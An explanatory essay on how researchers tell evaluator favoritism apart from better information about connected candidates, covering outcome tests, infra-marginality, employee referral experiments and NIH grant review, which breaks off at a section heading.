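# Favoritism or Better Information: How Evaluators Judge People They Know

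## How favoritism and better information can be told apart

When a company hires, a university promotes or an agency awards grants, some of the candidates usually have ties to the people who decide. They may be relatives, friends or former colleagues, come from the same town, or work in the same branch of science. These connected candidates often do better than strangers. One explanation is favoritism, in which the evaluator applies a lower bar to them. Another is an information advantage, in which the evaluator sees their quality more accurately than that of strangers. Much of that advantage is soft information, or knowledge that is hard to document, such as whether a person is reliable or has a good unpublished paper.

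Favoritism and better information can both give connected candidates a higher success rate. *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2012), a study of Spanish universities in years when a lottery picked the promotion committees, makes this point about earlier research. That research found that committees in France and Italy preferred connected candidates to others with similar publication records. The committees may have been doing favors, or they may have known more about their colleagues than a list of publications shows.

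An institution should keep evaluators away from people they know if those ties lead to favoritism, but the same rule makes decisions worse if the ties give evaluators better information. Li (2013) treats this as a trade-off in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, a study of grant reviewers, because an impartial panel may also be less expert.

### A signal and a bar

A simple model makes the two explanations precise. Each candidate has a quality *q* that nobody observes directly. The evaluator sees a signal *s*, such as an interview, a reading of the file, or a reputation, which equals *q* plus noise. The evaluator uses the signal to estimate *q* and selects every candidate whose estimate reaches a bar *c*.

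How much weight the signal deserves depends on its reliability, *ρ*, the share of the variation in signals that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and noise both follow bell curves, the best estimate is

*estimate = (1 − ρ) × group average + ρ × s*

Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, uses this formula, following a 1977 model by the economists Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain. An evaluator with a noisy signal keeps their estimate close to the group average, even after an impressive interview. In these terms, favoritism means a lower *c* for connected candidates, and an information advantage means a higher *ρ*.

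A higher *ρ* can raise the success rate of connected candidates without any contribution from *c*. When signals are clear, the evaluator's estimates spread out widely because the evaluator can tell good candidates from weak ones. When signals are noisy, the estimates cluster around the average. If the bar is well above the average, more estimates reach it when signals are clear.

Cornell and Welch (1996), in *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination*, built a theory of discrimination on this mechanism. In their model, the employer has no preference between groups, and the groups are equally good. But the employer judges people of the same background more accurately and hires the best prospect from a large pool, so the top applicant will probably come from that background. The model implies that this kind of discrimination is most likely to occur, and to last, in sectors where quality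 is important but hard to observe.

Suppose quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among both strangers and connected candidates, and the evaluator accepts anyone whose expected quality is at least 1. If the signals about strangers have reliability 0.5, the evaluator accepts 7.9% of them, and their average quality is 1.32. The evaluator knows the connected candidates better, so the signals about them have reliability 0.8. Without any favoritism, the evaluator then accepts 13.2% of connected candidates, and their average quality is 1.45.

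Suppose instead that the evaluator knows no more about connected candidates than about others, so reliability is 0.5 for everyone, but lowers the bar for connected candidates to 0.79. Again, 13.2% of them get in. Success rates alone could not distinguish this evaluator from the honest, well-informed one, but the average quality of the connected candidates who get in falls to 1.15.

A real evaluator might both know more about connected candidates and favor them. With reliability 0.8 and a bar of 0.9, 15.7% of connected candidates succeed. Those who succeed have an average quality of 1.37, still above the 1.32 for successful strangers, even though the evaluator accepts some connected candidates whose expected quality would be too low for a stranger.

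| Group | Reliability | Bar | Share who clear it | Their average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0.5 | 1 | 7.9% | 1.32 |
| Connected, clearer signal only | 0.8 | 1 | 13.2% | 1.45 |
| Connected, lower bar only | 0.5 | 0.79 | 13.2% | 1.15 |
| Connected, clearer signal and lower bar | 0.8 | 0.9 | 15.7% | 1.37 |

The information effect grows as the bar rises. If the bar were 2 for everyone, 1.27% of connected candidates would succeed, more than five times the 0.23% of strangers who would. A very selective institution could therefore fill up with its evaluators' acquaintances without any evaluator showing favoritism.

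### The outcome test and its weakness

The economist Gary Becker, who founded the economic study of discrimination in 1957, argued that a biased decision-maker must "act as if he were willing to pay something" for the bias. A bank that dislikes some borrowers, for example, turns down profitable loans to them. The loans it does make to them should then perform better than its other loans, because only exceptional applicants were approved. Researchers use this reasoning in the outcome test, which compares how people perform after selection to infer whether they faced the same standard. The test points to favoritism if people with ties to the evaluator perform worse than others after being selected.

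The test gives the right answer when the evaluator has only lowered the bar for friends, since their 1.15 is below the strangers' 1.32. It fails in the other two cases. When the evaluator only knows more about friends, friends outperform strangers, and a researcher who took the test literally would conclude that the evaluator had been harder on friends. The researcher would conclude the same when the evaluator knows more and also does favors, even though the evaluator was easier on friends.

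An average includes people who cleared the bar easily, and their quality is weak evidence of where the bar was. The marginal candidate, who only just got in, is more informative because in this model that candidate's expected quality equals the bar. Marginal strangers have an expected quality of 1 in all three cases. Marginal friends have an expected quality of 1 when the evaluator only knows more about them, 0.79 when the evaluator only does them favors, and 0.9 when both are true. Comparing the two groups therefore gives the correct verdict each time, since marginal friends fall below marginal strangers only when there is favoritism.

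Statisticians call the gap between averages and margins the problem of infra-marginality. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, illustrate it with a bank that lends to anyone at least 50% likely to repay. The bank applies the same rule to two groups, but 71% of borrowers in one group and 64% in the other repay, because the groups differed in risk to begin with. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice.

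Finding the marginal candidate is hard because records rarely show who only just got in. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of the theory, treats this as the main obstacle to using the test. Simoiu and colleagues tried to solve the problem by jointly estimating the bar and the distribution of risk in each group. Their method requires an assumption about the shape of that distribution, and Gaebler and Goel object that the results are sensitive to that assumption.

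Gaebler and Goel propose combining the outcome test with a benchmark test, which compares how often each group is accepted. They proved that, under one condition, at least one of the two tests must be correct. So if a group is accepted less often and performs better afterwards, it must have faced a higher standard. This works for the evaluator who only does favors, because strangers are accepted less often than friends and perform better. In the other two cases the tests disagree, so the researcher can draw no conclusion and misses the favor in the mixed case.

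The difficulty is the combined test's condition, which roughly holds when the evaluator finds both groups about equally hard to judge. Gaebler and Goel found it approximately true for racial groups in data on loans, law students, bail and police stops, but an information advantage violates it almost by definition. They illustrate the error this can cause with a hypothetical lender who applies the same standard to everyone. The group that is easier to judge gets loans less often (38% versus 50%) and repays more often (67% versus 62%), so the test wrongly indicates discrimination.

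In the model of friends and strangers, the same false alarm occurs when the bar is low. At a bar of −0.5 for everyone, 76% of strangers and 71% of connected candidates get in, because the evaluator can see which friends are weak. Admitted connected candidates average 0.43, compared with 0.29 for admitted strangers. By both tests, the evaluator would seem unfair to friends.

Gaebler and Goel warn that evaluators can create such differences in information themselves. Lenders who practiced redlining, the refusal of loans to minority neighborhoods, ignored evidence about individual borrowers that they could have used. Similarly, an evaluator who reads a friend's work closely and skims a stranger's creates their own information advantage. A test for a lower bar would not detect that kind of unfairness.

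*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) applies the combined test to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. The study concerns institutional prestige rather than personal ties, but the problem has the same form. Reviewers score each paper, and an area chair decides the borderline cases. Among 10,416 borderline papers from 2019 to 2025, those without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often at equal scores. The gap was 3.4 points where a preprint had revealed the authors before the decision and 0.2 points where none had.

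Ibrahim and colleagues used public records to check the rejected papers as well as the accepted ones, which helps separate favoritism from better information. A lower bar for friends makes both the accepted and the rejected friends weaker on average. A clearer signal makes the accepted friends better and the rejected ones weaker, because the evaluator sorts them more accurately. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether papers from less prestigious institutions faced a higher bar, in which case those papers should do better afterwards whether they were accepted or rejected. Across 27 tests, using measures such as citations and eventual place of publication, they found no disparity that matched the acceptance gap and survived correction for multiple testing.

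They do not think this clears the area chairs. A chair who recognizes a famous institution and correctly expects better papers from it might accept its papers over others with the same scores, while still applying the same bar for expected quality. Outcomes at the margin would then be equal, so the test would not detect the chair's use of the name. This would not be favoritism in the sense of a lower bar, but the conference's double-blind rules exist to prevent it.

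### What a marginal candidate can reveal

Economists disagree about how much it would prove if a researcher could identify the marginal candidates perfectly. The dispute grew out of David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang's 2018 study of American bail decisions. The courts in the study assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are stricter than others. Defendants whom a lenient judge releases and a slightly stricter one would detain are close to the margin, so their later misconduct should show what standard judges apply to each race.

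Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, replied that marginal outcomes reveal bias only if the decision-maker holds each group to a single bar that does not shift with characteristics hidden from the researcher. They call this the Extended Roy Model. Under that rule, the difference between marginal outcomes equals the difference between bars. They prove that in the more flexible Generalized Roy Model, where the bar can also depend on things the researcher does not see, comparing marginal outcomes can indicate bias where there is none, miss real bias, or point to the wrong group as the victim.

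Suppose a promotion committee requires fewer papers from better teachers and applies the same sliding scale to friends and strangers. Good teachers also tend to write more papers, and friends write more than strangers with equal teaching records. Friends can then qualify with weaker teaching records, for which the committee requires more papers. The friend who just qualifies will therefore have more papers than the stranger who just qualifies, and a researcher who counts only papers will think the committee was stricter with friends. This can happen even if friends and strangers are equally good teachers overall.

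Arnold, Dobbie and Yang responded by redefining bias as a difference between the bars that marginal people actually faced. This makes the test valid again, but Canay and colleagues object that the marginal people may differ in other ways. In the promotion example, the committee would count as biased under the new definition even though friendship plays no part in its scale.

Hull defends marginal comparisons on other grounds. If bias means any departure from accurate prediction of the outcome the decision-maker is supposed to care about, then unequal marginal outcomes reveal it even without the rigid rule. But such a finding usually cannot separate taste from honest error. In the numerical example, with reliability 0.5, an evaluator who keeps the bar at 1 for everyone but wrongly believes that connected candidates average 0.42 instead of 0 selects exactly the same people as one who knowingly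 lowers the bar for them to 0.79. Their decisions therefore cannot show whether an evaluator needs better data about friends, as the first does, or a conflict-of-interest rule, as the second does.

The data can partly test whether a single bar is plausible. If evaluators use one, those who admit more people must be reaching further down, so the marginal picks should get steadily worse as evaluators become more lenient. If they do not, the single-bar model is wrong. Hull argues that if they do, the model can represent the decisions without loss of generality. Canay and colleagues answer that a model can pass this check without being true, because the flexible model may fit the same data. They seem right on this point, so a claim about favoritism always rests partly on knowledge of what the evaluator was trying to do.

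### Level effects and slope effects

Another approach asks how closely decisions follow quality, which requires a measure of quality for rejected candidates too. For the same four groups as before, these are the chances of clearing the bar at three levels of true quality:

| Group | Quality 0 | Quality 1 | Quality 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| Connected, clearer signal only | 0.6% | 30.9% | 93.3% |
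| Connected, lower bar only | 5.7% | 28.1% | 66.3% |
| Connected, clearer signal and lower bar | 1.2% | 40.1% | 96.0% |

A lower bar helps connected candidates at every quality. A clearer signal helps the good ones a great deal and hurts the mediocre ones, who can no longer hide behind the noise. In this example the switch comes at a quality of 0.5. Favoritism therefore produces a level effect, which raises a connected candidate's chances whatever the quality. Information produces a slope effect, which makes decisions track quality more closely. Li, who went on to estimate both for American medical research grants, puts them in one regression:

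*D = α₀ + α₁Q + α₂R + α₃(R × Q) + controls + error*

Here *D* is 1 if the candidate succeeds and 0 otherwise, *Q* is measured quality, and *R* is 1 if the candidate has a tie to the evaluator. The coefficient *α₁* measures how much decisions respond to quality among strangers. The level effect is *α₂*, and the slope effect is *α₃*, the extra response to quality among connected candidates. Li derives the equation from a model in which reviewers get a private payoff from funding work related to their own. In that model, *α₂* is nonzero only if the private payoff is nonzero.

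A gap between equally good candidates can arise without bias, so the interaction term is still needed. Li criticizes treating such gaps in research funding as bias, and the table supports the criticism. At a quality of 1, connected candidates are almost twice as likely as strangers to succeed, even when the evaluator does them no favors and only knows more about them.

The level effect is also easy to misread as hostility toward friends. At a quality of 0, better information alone cuts connected candidates' chances from 2.3% to 0.6%. The size of this drop depends on how high the bar is, so Li's full equation includes the selectivity of each funding decision and allows the effect of selectivity to differ between connected and unconnected applicants.

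Errors in measured quality flatten the estimated relation between quality and success. If a researcher measures quality more accurately for connected candidates than for strangers, the estimated relation will be steeper for connected candidates even when the evaluator knows nothing extra about them.

### Three further explanations

A tie can be linked to success and later performance for reasons other than favoritism or better information. The tie may change effort or treatment after selection, the evaluator may value something the researcher does not measure, or the tie may be correlated with quality. Any study has to rule out these explanations too.

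A worker who got a job through a friend may try harder to avoid embarrassing the friend, or may work less hard because the friend will protect them. A manager may give an acquaintance better assignments. Later performance then partly reflects the tie itself, and a researcher can mistake help on the job for good judgment in hiring. Li describes a version of this problem in science. A grant pays for research, so a weak proposal funded as a favor may lead to more papers than an equally weak one that got nothing, which would make the favoritism look justified. The same could happen if established scientists collect citations simply because they are established, which sociologists call the Matthew effect.

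Evaluators may also value something that the data do not record. Zinovyeva and Bagues suggest willingness to help colleagues, which close colleagues can observe and outsiders cannot. A committee that values it might promote a friend with fewer publications while holding all candidates to the same overall standard. Canay and colleagues mention American colleges, which may lower their admission threshold for the children of graduates in the hope of donations. Whether such choices count as favoritism depends on whether the evaluator is serving the institution or a private interest, which performance data alone cannot show.

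Finally, good candidates may know more evaluators. A productive researcher writes with more co-authors and meets more of the people who later sit on committees. If the available measure of quality captures only part of what makes the researcher good, the effect of the unmeasured part will look like an effect of knowing an evaluator.

Random assignment of evaluators solves this last problem. Candidates apply first, and a draw then decides who will be evaluated by an acquaintance. Among candidates with the same chance of drawing an acquaintance, those who do and those who don't should be equally good on average, including in ways researchers can't measure. Any difference in their success therefore comes from knowing the evaluator.

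But drawing evaluators at random doesn't control for what happens after selection. A friend on the committee can still mentor the winner for years, and a grant still pays for papers. It also doesn't change what evaluators want. A professor who values helpful colleagues will still value them when assigned to a committee at random. This is also why Canay and colleagues argue that random assignment of judges can identify the marginal cases without making them informative about bias.

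To deal with those two problems, a researcher needs a measure of quality that selection cannot change and an evaluator whose goal is close to that measure. Canay and colleagues consider lending a reasonable candidate because loan officers work toward a well-measured objective and have detailed records of earlier borrowers' outcomes.

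## Employee referrals in hiring

In an employee referral, a worker recommends a friend, relative or former colleague for a job at their employer. *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that people find about half of American jobs and 25 to 40% of European ones through their contacts. Often a worker just mentions an opening to a cousin, but many companies also run formal programs that pay employees a bonus when the company hires someone they recommended.

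The referrer knows the candidate but the employer makes the decision, so either can show favoritism. The referrer may recommend a nephew who needs money over an acquaintance who would do the job better, and the employer may then hire the nephew to please the referrer. The economists Marcel Fafchamps and Alexander Moradi argue that opportunism among referrers lowered the quality of recruits to the colonial British army in Ghana. Francis Kramarz and Oskar Skans found a sign of favors by employers in parents' wage growth, which drops sharply just when their employer hires one of their children, as if the job were part of the parents' pay.

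A referral can also give an employer soft information that few résumés contain, such as whether the candidate turns up on time. It can be informative even if the referrer uses no judgment. If good workers tend to have good workers as friends, as in a 1991 model by the economist James Montgomery, an employer can do well by hiring the friends of its best staff. The tie between referrer and recruit may instead matter only after hiring, by making the recruit work harder.

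### What referrers know and whether they use it

A referrer who can spot a good worker may still prefer to recommend someone else. Beaman and Magruder (2012) tested this in *Who Gets the Job Referral?* by creating short-term jobs in Kolkata, India, and varying what they paid people for bringing in a recruit.

They describe the referrer's choice with a small model. One friend seems able and another seems weak, but the referrer's impressions are right only with probability *β*, which runs from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1 (certainty). The employer pays a fixed fee *f* for any recruit and a bonus *P* if the recruit turns out to be able. The referrer also benefits privately from helping a friend, perhaps because the friend will return the favor. That benefit is *σ₁* for the friend who seems able and *σ₂* for the one who seems weak. Recommending the first is worth *f + βP + σ₁*, and recommending the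 second is worth *f + (1 − β)P + σ₂*. The referrer therefore chooses the friend who seems able if

*P > (σ₂ − σ₁) / (2β − 1)*

The fixed fee doesn't affect whom the referrer chooses, because the referrer gets it either way. Suppose the weaker candidate is the referrer's brother, and helping him is worth 20 rupees more to the referrer than helping the other candidate. A referrer whose impressions are right 90% of the time will pass over the brother for any bonus above 25 rupees. If the impressions are right only 60% of the time, the bonus has to exceed 100 rupees, and no bonus will change the choice of a referrer who is guessing. An employer who pays only a fixed fee gets the brother however accurate the referrer's impressions are, so poor recruits don't prove that referrers can't tell which candidate is better.

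For a 2009 experiment, Beaman and Magruder's team went door to door in a residential area on the edge of Kolkata and invited households to send one man to a nearby site. Each man earned 135 rupees (about $3), more than the group's median daily income, for answering a survey and doing a task. The analysis covers 561 men who solved puzzles that involved arranging colored squares by logical rules, such as one square of each color in every row and column. Supervisors timed them and counted their mistakes.

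Each man could then earn a fee by returning with a male friend or relative "who would be good at the task you just completed." Beaman and Magruder randomly assigned the payment terms. Some men were offered a fixed fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees. Others were offered 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or up to 50 rupees, depending on how well the recruit did.

Such a bonus could also affect the recruit's effort, since a referrer might promise to share it. Beaman and Magruder prevented this by telling both men, before the recruit started work, that the referrer would receive the full bonus whatever happened. The bonus could then affect only whom the referrer chose.

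About 72% of the men came back with someone. Compared with men on fixed fees, those who could earn the 50-rupee bonus were about 8 percentage points more likely to bring a coworker and 7 points less likely to bring a relative. These are large shifts, because only about 12% of men on fixed fees brought a coworker and fewer than 15% brought a relative. The estimate for relatives is only borderline statistically significant, however. The 20-rupee bonus had no clear effect. The men probably had more to lose by passing over relatives than coworkers, since over 35% of the gifts they reported in the survey were between relatives and only 2% were between coworkers.

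Coworkers were not necessarily better recruits. Across all the men, recruits chosen under a bonus scored no higher than those chosen for a fixed fee. Only men who had done well on the puzzles themselves chose better recruits when offered a bonus. Under the larger bonus, a referrer who scored one standard deviation higher brought a recruit who scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher. Under a fixed fee, the two scores were almost unrelated. If able men simply had able friends, they should have brought better recruits under the fixed fee too. It seems they knew who was good but didn't act on it until they were paid to.

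Beaman and Magruder also asked the referrers to predict how many of the four puzzles their recruits would solve without mistakes. Among referrers with above-average scores of their own, each additional puzzle predicted was associated with a recruit's score 0.19 standard deviations higher. The other referrers' predictions were nearly useless. Those men had also turned from relatives to coworkers, so they were apparently trying to find better recruits but could not identify them.

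An employer could not easily have found the same people without help. Able referrers who were offered a large bonus had the same advantage after Beaman and Magruder controlled for the recruits' age, schooling, occupation, income and results on two standard cognitive tests, so what those referrers knew was soft information in the strict sense.

The evidence about the quality of recruits is weaker than the evidence about relatives and coworkers. More than a quarter of the men never returned, and able men were especially likely to return if they could earn the large bonus. Beaman and Magruder correct for this with data on rainfall, which kept some men at home for reasons unrelated to their friends' talents. Without the correction, the bonus shows no significant effect among the men who returned. In a second check, they give each missing recruit a score of zero, but that result partly reflects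 which men came back. They also acknowledge that the less able men may have had fewer able friends to choose from.

### Referred workers compared with strangers

Employers also want to know whether referred applicants are better than applicants nobody recommended. Company records are a poor guide because they only cover the performance of people the company hired. In *Why the Referential Treatment?*, Pallais and Sands (2016) avoided this problem by doing the hiring themselves and taking every applicant who met a basic wage limit.

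The researchers ran their experiment on oDesk, an online marketplace where mostly American employers hired freelancers around the world. In 2013 they hired experienced, well-rated, low-wage workers in the Philippines and asked each to name up to three others who were "highly qualified," without paying for the referrals. They then invited the people named, along with a random sample of other low-wage Filipino workers, to apply, and hired everyone who applied at $3 an hour or less. The referrers knew almost nothing about the coming task, so they couldn't choose people especially suited to it.

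Pallais and Sands made the clearest comparison four months after the first job, when they set up a second firm with a different name, location and writing style and offered work to the same referred and non-referred workers. They did not contact the referrers. Recruits at this firm had no friend to help with the work and no reason to think a friend's reputation was at stake.

The job was to answer questions about three musicians' Twitter accounts every day for five days, which mainly required diligence. Referred workers submitted answers on 76% of days, and non-referred workers were 11 percentage points less likely to submit on a given day. At the end, 82% of referred workers applied to continue, about 20 percentage points more than non-referred workers.

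The gap in submissions between referred and non-referred workers did not shrink when Pallais and Sands adjusted for experience, earnings, ratings, degrees and other résumé items. In the first job, referral still predicted who would submit work on the sixth and last day after they adjusted for performance on the first five. An employer could therefore have learned something from the referral even after giving everyone a trial.

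Some referrers brought in much better workers than others. When a referrer's submission rate in the first job was 10 percentage points higher, their recruit's submission rate at the second firm was about 3.4 points higher. Recruits from the worst fifth of referrers did worse than workers nobody had recommended. Recruits with closer ties to their referrers had weaker résumés, but in the first job they performed somewhat better than those résumés would predict. This fits soft information better than favoritism, since people who were only helping their friends would have had no reason to pick friends who were better than their résumés suggested.

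The non-referred group was unusual, however. Only 6% of the workers invited at random applied, compared with 68% of those with a referral, and the non-referred workers were less than half as likely to have held an oDesk job before. The experiment shows how the two kinds of applicant differ, which is what an employer needs to know, but not that referrers chose people better than the average oDesk worker.

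Pallais and Sands also can't tell whether the referrers judged well or just had friends like themselves. In Kolkata, able men brought better recruits only when a bonus depended on it, so resemblance alone was not enough. The online referrers received no bonus, but Pallais and Sands had told them that the firm wanted lasting relationships and might promote people. They could have lost future work by making a bad recommendation, whereas the men in Kolkata were doing a one-time job and had no reputation with the employer to protect. Referrers may need a bonus or the prospect of future work before they use what they know about the people they refer.

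### Why company records can mislead

Pallais and Sands used their data to simulate what a researcher would have seen if an ordinary employer had done the hiring. They assumed that the employer predicts how often each applicant will submit work and hires the half with the best predictions. The results depend on what the employer can see:

| What the employer sees | Referred applicants hired | Non-referred applicants hired | Submission rate, referred hires | Submission rate, non-referred hires |
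|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés only | 58% | 39% | 83% | 70% |
| Referrals only | 85% | 0% | 77% | none hired |
| Both | 79% | 9% | 79% | 76% |
| Neither (everyone hired) | 100% | 100% | 77% | 63% |

When an employer sees only résumés, the referred workers it hires are far more diligent than the others. An employer who also sees the referrals hires applicants without one only if their résumés are outstanding, and the gap in diligence falls to 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. A researcher with that employer's records might wrongly conclude that referrals contain no information. The gap is small because the employer has already used that information in choosing whom to hire. This is an example of infra-marginality in which the true difference between the two groups of applicants is known.

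Pallais and Sands think this could explain why earlier studies disagree. Emilio Castilla found that referred workers did better than others at a call center, while Gary Blau found that referred bank tellers did worse. In Burks, Cowgill, Hoffman and Housman's 2015 data from nine firms in call centers, trucking and high technology, referred applicants were more likely to get an offer and to accept it, and once hired they performed about as well as other workers on most measures.

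Judging by the simulation, an employer who uses referrals well should see equal performance, as those nine firms did. But referred truckers had fewer accidents, referred workers at high-tech firms produced more patents, and referred workers in general quit less often. At the call centers and trucking firms, referred workers were 10 to 11% less likely to leave in a given month. Avoiding a single crash or producing a single patent can be worth more than many days of slightly faster work, and a low quitting rate saves the cost of finding and training replacements. Burks and colleagues could calculate profit per worker only for call centers and trucking, and in both industries referred workers were more profitable on average.

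These records don't show why the firms preferred referred applicants. Pallais and Sands note that nepotism would also produce a higher offer rate. Fewer accidents could mean that referrers know who drives carefully, or that drivers take more care when a friend has vouched for them.

### Effort, discipline and teamwork

Pallais and Sands tested the last possibility in the first job they hired for, where workers answered questions about airline flights every other day for 12 days. They randomly divided the referrers into two groups. Referrers in one group received a report on their recruit after each working day and had reason to believe that their own promotion depended on the recruit's work. Referrers in the other group were told that the recruit's work would not affect them, and their recruits knew that the referrers would never see the results.

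Many referrers who got reports wrote back to apologize for missed deadlines and promised to encourage their friends. Even so, their recruits submitted work only 3.6 percentage points more often than unmonitored recruits, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unmonitored recruits submitted work 13 points more often than non-referred workers. Most of the referred workers' advantage therefore seems to have existed before the job began, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect of monitoring.

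Pressure on recruits through their referrers may be stronger in longer-lasting jobs. Pallais and Sands point out that oDesk jobs are short, so workers there may care less about what any one employer thinks of them. The economist Rachel Heath studied garment factories in Bangladesh, where referrers have more at stake. In her model, the factory penalizes the referrer if the recruit performs badly, so the recruit works hard to protect the referrer. Heath found that the wages of referrers and their recruits rise and fall together, as they would if factories held referrers responsible for their recruits. This pattern alone doesn't prove that factories do so, since friends may have similar abilities or go through the same good and bad months.

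If Heath is right, the factory can use the tie to discipline the recruit. It doesn't need to learn anything about the recruit in advance, because it can penalize someone the recruit cares about if the recruit does badly. It might then sensibly hire a referred applicant with credentials it would reject in a stranger. An outsider who saw only the credentials would suspect favoritism, although the factory would be serving its own interests.

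A tie can also make people more productive when they work together. In a third experiment, Pallais and Sands asked pairs of workers to agree on slogans for public service announcements. Each partner had part of the instructions. For a seat-belt campaign, one knew the slogan should be three words long, and the other knew it should be in capital letters. Every recruit worked once with their own referrer and once with someone else's.

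When recruits worked with a stranger, 34% of pairs submitted the same slogan. The rate was 37 percentage points higher when they worked with their own referrer. Pairs of friends were also 10 points more likely to submit a shared slogan that met both requirements, which 14% of the other pairs did. Better selection can't explain these differences, because the same recruits took part in both arrangements. An employer could therefore have a good reason to hire friends for the same team even if it knew every applicant's exact ability.

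### A referral program in a grocery chain

Friebel and colleagues tested a referral program at a supermarket chain in Eastern Europe, where about 60% of store staff left every year. They randomly divided all 238 stores into five groups and followed more than 10,000 workers for 13 months. One group had no program. In another, managers told staff that they could refer people but offered no money. The other three offered 50, 90 or 120 euros for each recruit. The company paid 15 euros when it hired the recruit and the rest if both the referrer and the recruit stayed for five months. The largest bonus equaled 40% of a cashier's monthly take-home pay.

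The program produced no referrals without a bonus, and even with a bonus of 120 euros, only 5% of new workers came through it. Surveys suggested that people found grocery jobs unattractive and that workers who cared about their friends hesitated to recommend the jobs to them. When the company later extended the program to logistics and food production, which people saw as better work, the share of hires from referrals was three times as high as in the stores.

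The company hired 85 of the 88 people its employees referred, compared with about 20% of other applicants. A lower bar for referrals probably doesn't fully explain this gap, because a lower bar alone should have let in worse workers, and the referred workers were 45% less likely to leave in any given month than similar colleagues. They were also absent less often, although that difference was not statistically significant.

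Part of the gap may come from the bonus, since referrers lost money if their recruits left early. Referred workers left at a 48% lower rate during the five months that counted toward the bonus and at a 28% lower rate afterwards, though the later difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But if recruits had stayed only for the bonus, an unusual number should have left once the referrer had collected it, and Friebel and colleagues saw no sign of that.

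Larger bonuses brought in more recruits but worse ones. In any given month, referred workers were 85% less likely to leave than non-referred workers where the bonus was 50 euros, 40% less likely where it was 90 and 35% less likely where it was 120. Friebel and colleagues suggest that employees who care about their friends recommend a job only to those it suits, and that a larger bonus makes them less careful. In Kolkata the larger bonus led some referrers to choose better recruits, but that bonus depended on how well the recruit did the work. The supermarket paid the same bonus for any cashier who stayed five months, regardless of performance.

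The division into referred and non-referred workers also understates how common ties were. In a survey of 154 workers hired during the trial, 27% had heard about the job from a friend or relative at the company. Most of them must have been in the "non-referred" group, because the referral program supplied so few people. If workers with informal ties also stay longer, the gap in retention between workers with and without ties is larger than the one Friebel and colleagues measured.

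The program reduced store turnover by about 15% and labor costs by up to 2.8%, far more than its 85 recruits could explain. About 95% of the savings came from workers who were not recruited through the program, and only about 5% came from referred workers staying longer than others. Turnover fell even in stores where nobody made a referral, and when the company later introduced the program in the comparison stores, their turnover fell to the same level.

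Friebel and colleagues attribute this to how employees felt about being asked. In surveys, workers valued having a say in whom they worked with and took the program as a sign of respect. Most of the savings had nothing to do with the quality of the people employees recommended, though a manager might credit the employees' knowledge of their friends.

### Applicants without contacts

Even if referrals give employers good information, they can shut out people who don't know anyone at the company. Hoffman (2017), in *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries*, lists nepotism and harm to under-represented minorities among the drawbacks. Employees at the supermarket chain tended to refer people who were demographically like themselves.

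Beaman, Keleher and Magruder, in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, studied referrals during a recruitment drive in Malawi. They asked some people to refer a man, some to refer a woman, and others to refer a candidate of either sex. Men who could choose freely referred few women, but men asked to refer a woman were able to find qualified ones.

The men in Malawi knew suitable women but didn't use that knowledge, just as the able men in Kolkata didn't use theirs when paid a fixed fee. Their referrals therefore aren't explained by a lack of information, as they would be in Cornell and Welch's model, where people judge members of their own group more accurately. An employer whose workers hold back such knowledge can reach the missing candidates by asking for them.

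Asking employees to refer particular kinds of candidates doesn't help people whom no employee knows. *The Formation of Job Referral Networks*, a study of a mid-size town in northern Ethiopia where employers often hire through referrals, found that many residents had no access to the local networks through which people hear about jobs. Pallais and Sands suggest giving such people other ways to show their ability. That should help if employers use referrals to learn about candidates, but it would help less if employers want friends who work well together, and might help even less if the cause is nepotism.

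Their simulation also shows that an employer who uses referrals can exclude many applicants without any favoritism. The employer who saw both résumés and referrals cared only about diligence, yet hired 79% of referred applicants and 9% of the others. With résumés alone, the employer would have hired 39% of the others, and the submission rate, the share of the time that workers submitted their work, would have been only slightly lower, at 78.5% instead of 79.1%. Ignoring referrals would matter more where résumés are uninformative or expensive to check, since referrals alone raised the submission rate from 71% under random hiring to 77.5%.

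## Grant reviewers who work in the applicant's field

Li measured both favoritism and better information in grant decisions at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Employers seldom learn how rejected applicants would have performed, which makes it hard to tell why they prefer referred ones. But scientists who fail to win a grant usually keep publishing, so a researcher can look up their later work.

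The ties in this study are intellectual, meaning that the reviewer has used the applicant's research, whether or not the two have met. Such a reviewer may be better at judging the proposal, but may also want the specialty to get more money. Li quotes a reviewer who recalled thinking during a meeting that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science." Reviewers could also be biased against applicants in their own specialty if they see them as rivals.

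### How the NIH funds a project

The R01 is the NIH's main research grant and accounts for half of its grant spending. Li puts the average award at $1.7 million over three to five years. A committee of working scientists, called a study section, evaluates each application. About 180 of these are standing committees with a theme, such as cell signaling, and each meets three times a year to review 40 to 80 applications.

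In the years Li studied, up to three members read an application first. They scored the importance of the problem, the novelty of the idea, the soundness of the method, the applicant and the applicant's institution. The committee rejected the weakest third to half of applications on these scores alone. It discussed the others, and every member then voted anonymously on a scale from 1.0 (best) to 5.0. The NIH averaged the votes and converted the average into a percentile rank among the applications the committee reviewed that year.

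Each application also belonged to one of the NIH's institutes, and the institute, not the committee, awarded the money. It funded its applications in order of rank until its budget ran out. The worst rank it could afford to fund was called its payline. Institutes departed from the order in fewer than 4% of cases, so a reviewer who moved an application a few places could decide whether it got funded.

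### Comparing applicants with equally many ties

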